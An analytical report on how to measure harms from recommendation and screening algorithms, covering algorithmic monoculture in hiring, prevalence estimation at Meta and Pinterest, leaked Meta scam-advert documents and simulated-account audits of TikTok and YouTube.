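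To prove this, let x be the average score of fraudsters and y that of honest advertisers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model predicts perfectly.

Even a platform that applies one cost-minimising threshold to perfectly calibrated scores will usually produce unequal error rates, so unequal rates do not prove that a model was built carelessly or with prejudice. But honest new advertisers still bear more of the errors because other new advertisers commit fraud. The base rates may also be wrong. If the platform has investigated new advertisers more thoroughly in the past, its records will exaggerate how much more often they cheat, and a model that appears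 calibrated on those records will not be. The same problems make it hard to interpret the racial and other disparities that researchers have measured in hiring and advertising.

### Many employers, one model

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, all ten reject the same 20%. In both cases, a suitable person who applies to all ten receives two wrongful rejections on average. Each employer's error rate is also 20% in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference.

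When many decision-makers use the same or similar models, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes its spread partly to cost, since few organisations can afford to build their own systems. It also reports Creel and Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even when the model is accurate overall.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem with records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish people who already do that job from random profiles in its database. It recommends applicants who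 score at least 0.5, and on average it doesn't recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these applications as rejected because a recruiter is unlikely to look at them further.

Different jobs usually have different models, but an applicant's game results are reused for 330 days, so a poor result can affect their applications to several employers. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% were rejected for all four, compared with roughly 3% if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate. Only 522 people applied for ten jobs, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected for all ten. In a more careful comparison that used each job's rejection rate, more people were rejected everywhere than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

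Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce, so they suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from centralised screening. The comparison is limited because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them separately would still tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the rejections were wrongful.

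The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. None of the 939 people with usable results was rejected by every model, and even the least successful was recommended by 52. But nobody applies for every job, so the simulation limited people to jobs that similar applicants had sought. They then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

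Some applicants may be rejected by every firm even if the firms use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every firm used the same job description, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

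### When the number of jobs is fixed

The example of the ten employers assumes that each one accepts everybody above a fixed cutoff. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that employers have a limited number of jobs to fill. If 100 people compete for 80 jobs, 20 will be left without one whether or not the employers share a model, because an employer whose favorite candidate has taken another job moves down the list. Sharing a model changes which 20 people are left out.

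Hedden and Raghavan argue that separate models can leave out the same people year after year, an objection a critic might raise against a shared model. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B goes without a job despite coming second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, B is left out again. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have changed who went without a job.

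Creel gives a different reply, arguing that an applicant whom a model screens out never gets the chance to be considered by a human. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this chance is worth much to someone who would not have got the job anyway, although they accept that an interview can give them practice or encouragement.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the argument that separate models make better decisions together. In their simulations, with 1,000 candidates and imperfect estimates of each one's ability, firms with independent models hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate model. With a fixed number of jobs, hiring better people reduces wrongful exclusion, because fewer good candidates lose out to worse ones. But the best results came from a shared model that averaged all the separate estimates. The harm in these simulations came from using too little information,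 which a shared model can avoid. They acknowledge that combining everyone's information may be impractical, and that real models make similar mistakes, which reduces the advantage of having many.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice or their own interests. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, though a few people could still lose a great deal within that bound.

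The defence based on scarce jobs works less well for feeds. When one firm hires a person, the others must consider someone else, but any number of platforms can show or suppress the same post. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where one actor could win every prize if all the juries used the same ranking. Similarly, if several platforms adopted one filter that mistook videos about recovering from self-harm for videos that encourage it, those videos could disappear from all of them.

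Shared information can also prevent people from discovering their mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan model a series of people who each choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the option that is actually better has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never learn their mistake. They prove that over a long enough period this failure is less likely when people are divided into groups that don't share results with each other, because each group has its own chance of a lucky start. Large platforms reduce the risk by showing some items that they expect to do less well.

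### Recommendations that leave people worse off

All these models compare one group or system with another. For an individual, the more direct question is whether following a recommendation was better than ignoring it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* addresses this by simulating 250 travelers in an artificial city. After work, each traveler chooses a leisure activity, such as a meal or a museum visit, and may accept a recommended place. A trip's benefit is the enjoyment of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there.

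The simulation runs for 60 days, and the researchers measure results on the last. They then repeat it with the same travelers and no recommender, which reveals how each person would have fared alone. Their over-recommendation cost is the average loss among people who would have done better without the recommendation:

over-recommendation cost = average of (benefit of own choice − benefit of recommended trip), over the people left worse off

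| System | Left worse off | Left better off | Over-recommendation cost | Average benefit of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | – | – | – | 0.052 |
| Standard recommender | 39.7% | 43.8% | 0.387 | 0.089 |
| Recommender with a regret limit | 31.3% | 51.8% | 0.351 | 0.242 |
| Recommender that knows everyone's tastes | 27.8% | 53.4% | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The standard recommender raised the average benefit, but it left almost as many people worse off as better off. The version with a regret limit withheld any suggestion predicted to fall too far short of the best available option. It left about a fifth fewer people worse off, and their losses were slightly smaller.

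The over-recommendation cost is misleading without the share of people affected, because a system that harmed one person badly would have a higher cost than one that harmed everybody mildly. Multiplying the two figures gives the average loss across all travelers, which is about 0.154 for the standard recommender and 0.110 with the regret limit. Neither figure shows whether the same people lose every day, because the researchers measured only one day.

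Even the recommender with perfect knowledge of people's tastes left 27.8% of them worse off, partly because it didn't account for the traffic its own recommendations caused. The standard recommender's poor knowledge of its users therefore can't explain most of the 39.7% who were worse off under it.

A simulation can run the same person's evening twice, which no experiment on real people can do, but only because its designers decided in advance what makes an evening good. They also invented the travelers' personalities, tastes and willingness to follow advice. These are plausible, but nobody has checked them against the behavior of real people. The travelers all drive, and their city is a grid. The 39.7% follows from these choices and is not an estimate for any real app.

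The hiring simulations have a similar limitation, since their results depend on how strongly the designers assume that employers' errors are correlated. A simulation can establish that a mechanism would produce a certain pattern of harm under stated assumptions, but not that the mechanism operates on a real platform, how many people it affects, or whether the model omits some harm. For example, the travel simulation includes lost time and fuel but leaves out fraud and eating disorders, so its results can't show whether travelers would suffer them.

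## Company measurements, leaked documents and known failures

A company that runs a platform has much of the data that researchers must invent for a simulation. Its logs record what each user saw and did, but not which items were harmful. Somebody has to examine an item to decide that, and nobody can examine billions of views a day. Companies therefore label samples, check new versions before launch, survey users and collect complaints. They publish few of the results, so much of what outsiders know comes from internal documents that reached journalists.

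### Estimating prevalence

Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the harm per view. Facebook could count the views but had no good way to compare the harm of seeing hate speech with that of seeing graphic violence. Its prevalence metric measures views but not the harm per view. Using the metric to measure impact therefore means assuming that impact is proportional to views, as the company acknowledges in Meta's *Prevalence*. That assumption fails if repeated exposure does extra damage.

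Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. According to Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019), the estimate covers views of harmful posts that the company found too late, was still reviewing, misjudged or never noticed.

Rare harms are difficult to measure from a random sample of views. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 views contains ten harmful ones on average, but chance could easily make it 4 or 16. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, picks items with a probability proportional to their views that day multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. This puts 6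 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as picking by views alone. To correct for the uneven selection, Pinterest counts an item a tenth as much if its risk score made it ten times more likely to be picked.

A large language model labels the sampled items, so Pinterest can measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. The system can typically detect a week-to-week relative change of 5–6.5%, and it alerts an engineer to changes that large.

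Labelling errors can distort the result more than sampling does. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of harmful views that the model labels correctly and f the share of harmless views that it wrongly labels harmful. Then

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose that 0.1% of views are of harmful content, and that a model correctly labels a share r = 90% of those views as harmful but also wrongly labels a share f = 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million views, it labels 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, so measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. If the true figure then halves, the measured one falls by only 24%. A company that knows r and f can recover the true figure as (measured prevalence − f)/(r − f). Pinterest makes this correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured figure or the model's labels drift too far from those of human reviewers.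 It keeps the absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method but can't learn how much harmful content Pinterest shows.

Meta's published figures depend on who labels the sample. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. If the new labels are accurate, the earlier labelling missed roughly a third of the violations. Meta also plans to use AI in these measurements from its next report, which may make comparisons over time even harder.

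Prevalence measures only harmful exposure. In 2025, Meta began publishing a measure of wrongful exclusion called precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also put mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even a rate below 0.1% could mean hundreds of millions of mistaken removals. Precision also doesn't count posts that the ranking system demoted by mistake.

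### Safety checks on new versions

Prevalence can also serve as a guardrail in an A/B test, a measure that a new version should not worsen even if it raises engagement. Labelling a separate sample for every version in every experiment would cost too much, so Pinterest uses a cheaper estimate. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* that this estimate covers about 100 experiments a day.

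The method groups items by their score from an existing model and uses the daily labelled sample to find the prevalence within each group. It then estimates the prevalence for each version in an experiment using only the share of that version's views that goes to each group. In an invented example, 0.1% of views in the low-score group are harmful and 20% in the high-score group. If the old version sends 10% of its views to the high-score group, its estimated prevalence is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.09%. If the new version sends 5% there, the estimate falls to about 1.10%.

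Xu and colleagues checked the method against labelled samples about 300 times. Its 95% confidence interval contained the sample's estimate in 92% of the checks. In a test of a stricter filter, however, the method estimated that one category fell by 1.03 percentage points, while the labelled samples showed a fall of 0.70 points. Both estimates indicated that the filter worked, but the method's estimate of the effect was almost 50% larger.

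The method also can't detect harm that the scoring model misses. If a new version promotes low-scoring harmful videos, the share of views in each group may not change, so the estimate may not change either. A team that relied on the estimate alone could launch that version without noticing the harm.

### Surveys and complaints

Prevalence is the share of views that are of harmful content, while a survey can estimate the share of people who have seen such content. CBS News describes a lawsuit that cites a 2021 Meta report, in which 8% of surveyed Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had seen self-harm content there in the past week. A very low prevalence could produce that result. If one view in 12,000 is harmful, the harmful items fall at random, and each teenager sees 1,000 items a week, 8% of teenagers will see at least one harmful item that week.

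Surveys rely on people's memories and on their own ideas of what counts as self-harm content. Because people judge the content for themselves, surveys can also capture distressing posts that break no rule. A company could also use its logs to calculate the share of daily users who saw at least one violation, which Dobi and colleagues call user reach and leave for future work at Pinterest.

User reports are a poor guide to how common a harm is. Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed reports correlated only weakly with prevalence. Many people don't report what they see, and people who seek out harmful material have little reason to report it.

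In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. The figures come from internal documents that Reuters reviewed for a 2025 series, which The Pulitzer Prizes have republished. Users who learn that reporting achieves nothing may stop reporting, and the number of reports will then fall even if the number of scams doesn't.

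### AI agents that diagnose failures

Engineers can see from an average whether a recommender is getting better or worse, but not whom it serves badly or why. To find that out, they have usually read through individual sessions, which they can do only on a small scale. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026), a paper by engineers at Disney, describes a system that gives this work to AI agents. They tested it on two streaming platforms, a family-oriented one (Platform A) and one for a general audience (Platform B).

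A language model first judged whether the recommendations in each session had served the user well. Other agents sorted the bad sessions into types of failure, suggested causes and proposed changes to the recommender's code. Engineers reviewed the proposals.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged | 96,801 | 101,594 |
| Sessions judged bad | 18,901 (19.5%) | 4,154 (4.1%) |
| Bad sessions with the wrong genre | 9,135 (48.3%) | 1,911 (46.0%) |
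| Bad sessions with age-inappropriate suggestions | 533 (2.8%) | 76 (1.8%) |
| Total cost | $349 | $253 |

Kim and colleagues warn against comparing the platforms' rates of bad sessions, because the judging model had different instructions for each. On Platform A, the agents attributed bad sessions to a ranking model that gave too much weight to globally popular titles. On Platform B, they found too little filtering by users' demographics, which let through content unsuitable for some ages.

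AURA grades severity by how many of the bad sessions a failure affects. It therefore rated wrong genres "critical" on both platforms, but age-inappropriate suggestions "medium" on Platform A and "low" on Platform B. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that frequency differs from harm, and a special rule keeps rare safety problems on the list.

To check the diagnoses, a panel of three other language models reviewed about 200 of the judging model's verdicts on each platform. A majority of the panel agreed with 96% of the verdicts on Platform A and 88% on Platform B. Kim and colleagues have not yet done an independent human audit. In an early run, an agent produced 904 session identifiers that weren't in the data, so the software now deletes any such identifiers.

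The engineers tested two of AURA's proposed fixes for the genre problem on Platform B. One gave the ranking model a direct comparison between the user's preferred genres and the genre of each candidate title. The other made the model give more weight to the parts of the user's viewing history relevant to the candidate. Neither changed overall accuracy measures by more than about 0.1%.

Kim and colleagues found no improvement from the fixes, either in the average across all sessions on Platform B or when they separately tested the 1,911 sessions with the wrong genre. The average alone could have hidden a real improvement, because those sessions were less than 2% of the total and a 5% gain in them alone would have raised the average by less than 0.1%.

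The agents may have misdiagnosed the cause, or the fixes may not have addressed it. The test also used old data, which favors the old system's choices, and Kim and colleagues had not run a live experiment.

### Two ranking failures

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The ranking system was meant to demote posts from accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation, but it was promoting them instead. Views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

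The engineers could not at first find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the problem on March 11, 2022, about five months after they first noticed it. The cause was a bug introduced in 2019 that had no noticeable effect until October 2021. During the failure, the system also did not demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

The report estimated that the failure exposed up to half of News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This does not mean that half the views went to harmful posts. Meta confirmed the bug but said it had caused only small, temporary increases in internal metrics on five occasions. Both accounts could be true, because a 30% rise in views for a small group of accounts may barely change an average across the whole feed.

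In February 2025, Instagram users complained that Reels, the app's short-video feed, was recommending one video after another of people being beaten or killed. *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, CNN) dates the complaints to Tuesday, February 25, while *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* (CBS News) dates them to the next day. On Thursday, Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error, but it did not explain the cause. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the number of people affected was unclear and that some of them had turned on a setting meant to filter out sensitive content.

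A student who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos told CBS News that his months-old posts suddenly went viral, and estimated that he gained 200,000 followers that day. Instagram had therefore been hosting at least some of these videos for months, and the error was in recommending them. The problem also extended beyond that week. CBS News identified more than 300 accounts that Instagram recommended even though it had flagged some of their posts as sensitive.

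Both failures involved content that a platform may allow but tries not to promote. Meta's published prevalence figures count only views of content that breaks its rules, so they would leave out much of the harm from failures like these.

### What Instagram showed to vulnerable teenagers

Meta's researchers studied this kind of permitted but potentially harmful content. They surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then manually reviewed a sample of what each had seen over three months. Reuters revealed the study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle reprinted the article as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

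The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged people's body types or related to disordered eating. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, this content made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A broader group of sensitive posts, including those about risky behavior, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the 223 teenagers saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

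An average would hide this difference. If everyone in the study saw the same number of posts, eating-disorder-related content made up about 4.7% of the posts they saw, and the vulnerable teenagers, who were 19% of the sample, accounted for 43% of the views of this content.

Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. The researchers were not surprised, because Meta had designed those tools to catch rule violations and had only recently begun building a tool for sensitive content.

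The study can't establish whether the posts made the teenagers feel worse. The researchers noted that teenagers who already felt bad about themselves might have sought out such content. The reported percentages also don't separate recommended posts from posts by accounts the teenagers had chosen to follow.

Jenny Radesky, a pediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and its findings disturbing. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He also said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers.

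### Meta's scam adverts

The scam-advert documents are more revealing about costs because they include Meta's estimates of what it earned from harmful adverts and what it would lose by removing them. In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that it showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, those with clear signs of fraud. In another, it estimated that these adverts brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from a wider category that included scams, illegal gambling and banned products.

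Before each advert auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans advertisers only if that probability is at least 95%. Likely fraudsters below the threshold can keep advertising but must pay more to win an auction. This "penalty bid", as Meta calls it, reduces the number of scam adverts but brings in more money from each one that still runs. Stone said that tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

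Personalisation can concentrate the harm from scam adverts on the people who click on them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest and is likely to show those people more scam adverts. Some of them may be the people most likely to lose money.

### What the 95% rule implies

By the threshold formula, the 95% rule implies an error-cost ratio of 19 to 1, meaning that removing an honest advertiser counts as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place. If the software is well calibrated, 94 of every 100 advertisers it rates as 94% likely to be fraudulent are fraudsters, and Meta would leave them all in place to avoid removing the six honest ones.

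The 19-to-1 ratio assumes that 95% of the advertisers rated 95% likely to be fraudulent really were. If only 80% were, the ratio would be 4 to 1. The calculation also assumes that Meta set the threshold to minimise error costs, but Meta may have chosen it for legal reasons or to protect revenue.

The formula also compares a ban with doing nothing, but Meta charges suspects it doesn't ban a higher price. If higher prices deter some fraud, leaving a suspect on the platform does less damage, and a high threshold for bans is easier to justify. The ratio also reflects only the costs Meta considered, which may not have included victims' losses.

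### Revenue limits on enforcement

The documents suggest that lost revenue influenced enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The limit also counted lost revenue from honest adverts that the team blocked by mistake. Meta was earning about 26 times that amount from higher-risk scam adverts every six months. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

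Meta also gave its bigger customers more leeway. It blocked a small advertiser only after catching it promoting financial fraud at least eight times, while some large advertisers collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have reduced the problem further. In 2024, it calculated that scams and other banned adverts brought in about 19% of its advertising revenue from China. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and relaxed some restrictions, and by mid-2025 the figure was back to about 16%. The timing can't prove that these changes caused the rise, but the earlier drop shows that Meta could get the figure below 19%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

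Identity checks for advertisers present a similar trade-off. In Meta's tests, the checks immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in places that required them. But staff estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. When Taiwan required the checks, Meta showed the blocked adverts more often in other countries, and its staff noted that this would move the harm to those countries.

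Even perfect enforcement of Meta's rules would have missed many scams. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, its staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The rest included offers of fake concert tickets and job adverts from scammers posing as major technology companies.

### Meta's reply and the limits of leaked documents

Meta said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company later found the true figure to be lower, because the estimate had included many legitimate adverts. Meta did not provide the lower figure. Stone also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall may reflect real progress, but user reports are an unreliable measure of how many scam adverts people see.

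Meta later reported removing more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025. This can't be compared with the estimate of 15 billion a day, which counts views, because a removed advert may have had any number of views, including none. In Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the journalist Casey Newton suggests that Meta lags behind Google, which removed 415 million scam adverts in 2024. But more removals could mean either better detection or more scams, and Newton notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams.

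Leaked documents are most useful as evidence of what a company knew and which trade-offs it considered. For example, Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, and separately noted that adverts with a higher legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months. The documents are weaker evidence of scale, because an early estimate may be wrong and a later correction may not have leaked. They also can't show how typical the leaked discussions were, whether every proposal became policy, or how many people lost money after seeing an advert.

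The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought adverts that promised an implausible return of 10% a week. He bought them through agencies working with Meta's Chinese partners, and they reached more than 20,000 users. This confirmed that such adverts could get past Meta's checks, though one small test can't measure how often they do.

Even someone with complete access to a company's files could miss damaging facts, because staff may leave them out. According to Loupia (2026), in *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité*, a Meta lawyer ordered some data on teenagers' safety removed from an internal presentation in 2023. Official reports can also be misleading. *Measuring Risk*, a study by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, found significant gaps between what Meta and TikTok told EU regulators about their safety measures and how well those measures worked according to internal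 documents.

Companies can also influence what outsiders find in their own searches. After Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library for scams, its staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. Stone said this was not misleading, because the adverts were also removed from Meta's platforms. But the deletions improved the search results faster than the platforms as a whole, so regulators who relied on those results would have overestimated the progress.

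## Audits with simulated accounts

In a simulated-account audit, outsiders open accounts on the platform and record what it recommends to those accounts. They can learn more this way than from a public advert library, and they don't need the company's cooperation.

### How an audit works

1. Researchers create accounts and decide what the platform learns about each one, such as its age, gender and country.
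2. They train each account by searching for, watching or liking videos on a chosen subject.
3. The account then scrolls through its feed under fixed rules. For example, it might watch every cooking video to the end and skip everything else after two seconds.
4. A program records each recommended video.
5. People or a language model label the videos against a written definition, such as the platform's own rules on eating disorders.
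6. The researchers compare the results with those of control accounts, which ideally differ from the test accounts in only one respect.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 videos recommended to an account are harmful. This proves that the platform recommends harmful videos to such an account, but it doesn't explain why. The cause could be the account's stated age, the videos it watched, whatever is popular that week, or chance, and testing each of these explanations requires a different control.

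| Control account | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Same profile, no particular interest | The effect of the account's behavior |
| Same behavior, different stated age | The effect of the stated age |
| Same profile and behavior, a year later | A change in the system, in the available videos, or in both |
| Same profile and behavior, same day | How much feeds differ by chance |

*Amplifying Antisemitism* examines what TikTok and the video site Rumble recommend to British children. Its analysts set up ten TikTok profiles of 15-year-olds. Eight had an interest, such as far-right politics or male lifestyle influencers, and two were neutral controls with no particular interest. The analysts watched videos by hand for an hour and a half, then a bot took over for 14 days and collected more than 5,500 recommendations. The neutral profiles were needed to tell whether antisemitic videos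 in the far-right profile's feed reflected its interests or what TikTok shows every British teenager. But with only two of them, one unusual feed could distort the comparison.

Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, varied the stated age instead, creating accounts for 13- and 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and assessing 3,000 recommended videos. When the researchers only scrolled on YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to the 13-year-olds' accounts were harmful, compared with about 8% for the 18-year-olds' accounts. Most of the harm was low in severity, and the study used few accounts, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, a platform that protects children should show them fewer harmful videos than it shows adults, so even equal rates would have been a poor result.

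### Drift towards polarising topics on TikTok

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok gradually steers users towards divisive subjects. They ran 68 accounts through servers in the United States. The accounts simulated users interested in the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, most of whom took one side of their topic. Cooking served as a neutral topic for comparison.

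To train an account, the researchers had it search for its topic until it had watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its views. After a day's wait, it scrolled through TikTok's "For You" feed for up to an hour a day. It watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its views, and skipped the others after one or two seconds. Most accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked cooking videos. The main runs lasted 15 days in September 2025, and the whole audit covered more than 80,000 different videos.

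The researchers trained the first 32 accounts on both cooking and a divisive topic. Videos matching either interest soon made up about 70% of the accounts' feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Three days in, the researchers gave the accounts another 25 videos on the divisive topic, which had little effect.

Another 32 accounts trained only on a divisive topic, although they still rewarded any cooking videos they came across. The results differed enormously by topic:

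| Topic | Videos on the topic, across eight accounts |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of the climate, vaccine and flat-earth accounts. The politics accounts' feeds settled at about a quarter cooking videos and a larger share of political ones. These accounts mostly received videos from their own side, and the balance between the two sides stayed steady.

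The growth of cooking videos in the accounts' feeds is weak evidence that TikTok suppresses divisive topics. The accounts engaged with cooking videos, which are plentiful, so a recommender that treated every topic alike might also have filled their feeds with them. The differences between the four divisive topics are more informative, because all 32 accounts followed the same rules. The number of videos available on each topic may still explain part of these differences, but Pecher and colleagues found that the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were about equally popular, at 20–30 million uses.

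Accounts trained on vaccine misinformation received an average of only about two videos on vaccines in 15 days. This is reassuring if harmful exposure is the main concern. But TikTok also recommended almost nothing about climate change to the half of the climate accounts that had trained on videos calling for action on it. That would be a wrongful exclusion for a user who wants accurate information about the climate.

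In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts, which had been trained on content from both sides of US politics and rewarded both. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the balance of political videos shown to these accounts moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. The researchers suggest that US events at the time may have caused the tilt.

The audit had only four accounts for each side of each topic, yet it reports p-values as small as 10⁻³⁵. A test can produce such values only by counting many half-hour intervals from the same account as separate observations. Successive intervals on one account resemble each other, so the p-values make the results look more certain than they are. Pecher and colleagues kept the number of accounts low partly for ethical reasons, because the accounts liked and bookmarked conspiracy videos, which could help those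 videos spread.

### Eating-disorder videos on YouTube

Campaign groups also run audits, usually with simpler designs. For *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate registered an account as a 13-year-old American girl. Its researchers opened a video that she might find by searching for popular eating-disorder terms and recorded the top ten videos in the "Up Next" panel. They did this 100 times, clearing the account's history and cookies each time.

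The researchers judged that 344 of the 1,000 recommended videos broke YouTube's rules on eating disorders. Another 294 were about eating disorders or weight loss but did not clearly break those rules. About 5% of the 1,000 contained material on suicide or self-harm. *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, classified 33 of 100 recommendations as harmful in a smaller test for the European Union.

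The group published new tests in July 2026, a year after the main child-protection duties of Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. Citinewsroom's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report, describes the British test. After the simulated girl viewed ten potentially harmful videos about dieting and body image, the researchers classified about a tenth of the next 100 recommendations as harmful, compared with a quarter in 2024. Across the United States, Britain and the EU, the share fell from one in three to one in nine, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026).

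Google, which owns YouTube, said that its commitment to stopping the spread of harmful content was "steadfast" and that it had removed the videos featured in the report for breaking its rules. The removals suggest that the group labelled those videos correctly, although a campaign group naturally features its clearest cases.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The fall of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way if the 100 British recommendations in each year were independent. The true margin is wider because the recommendations came from only ten starting videos, and those beside the same video tend to resemble each other.

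The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Alexandra Johnson, who manages research at the group, said the results showed that regulation has an impact. But the group got similar results in the United States, where neither the British nor the European law applies. YouTube may have changed its system worldwide in response to those laws, or for other reasons.

Every test began with a worrying video, so the results cover only what happens after a teenager finds one and can't show how often teenagers do. The 2024 report also warned of a "rabbit hole", which develops over a series of recommendations, but its method could not detect one because the researchers cleared the account's history after each video. The tests also counted only harmful exposure, so the group's headline measure would improve even if YouTube achieved its lower figure partly by hiding videos about recovery.

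### Testing safety features

Simulated accounts can also test a company's promises about particular features. Such a test doesn't always need a control account, because the company has already described what should happen. *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) reports one such test, in which most of the features failed. Social media companies have pointed to these features for years as proof that they put young users' wellbeing first. But a count of failures gives every feature equal weight, so it doesn't measure how much protection children lose.

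In 2024, the researchers auditing YouTube used its reporting tool to flag 100 of the recommended videos that they considered harmful. A week later, YouTube had removed 17, restricted one to adults and added a panel with crisis resources to another. It had done nothing about the other 81, and nothing changed in the second week.

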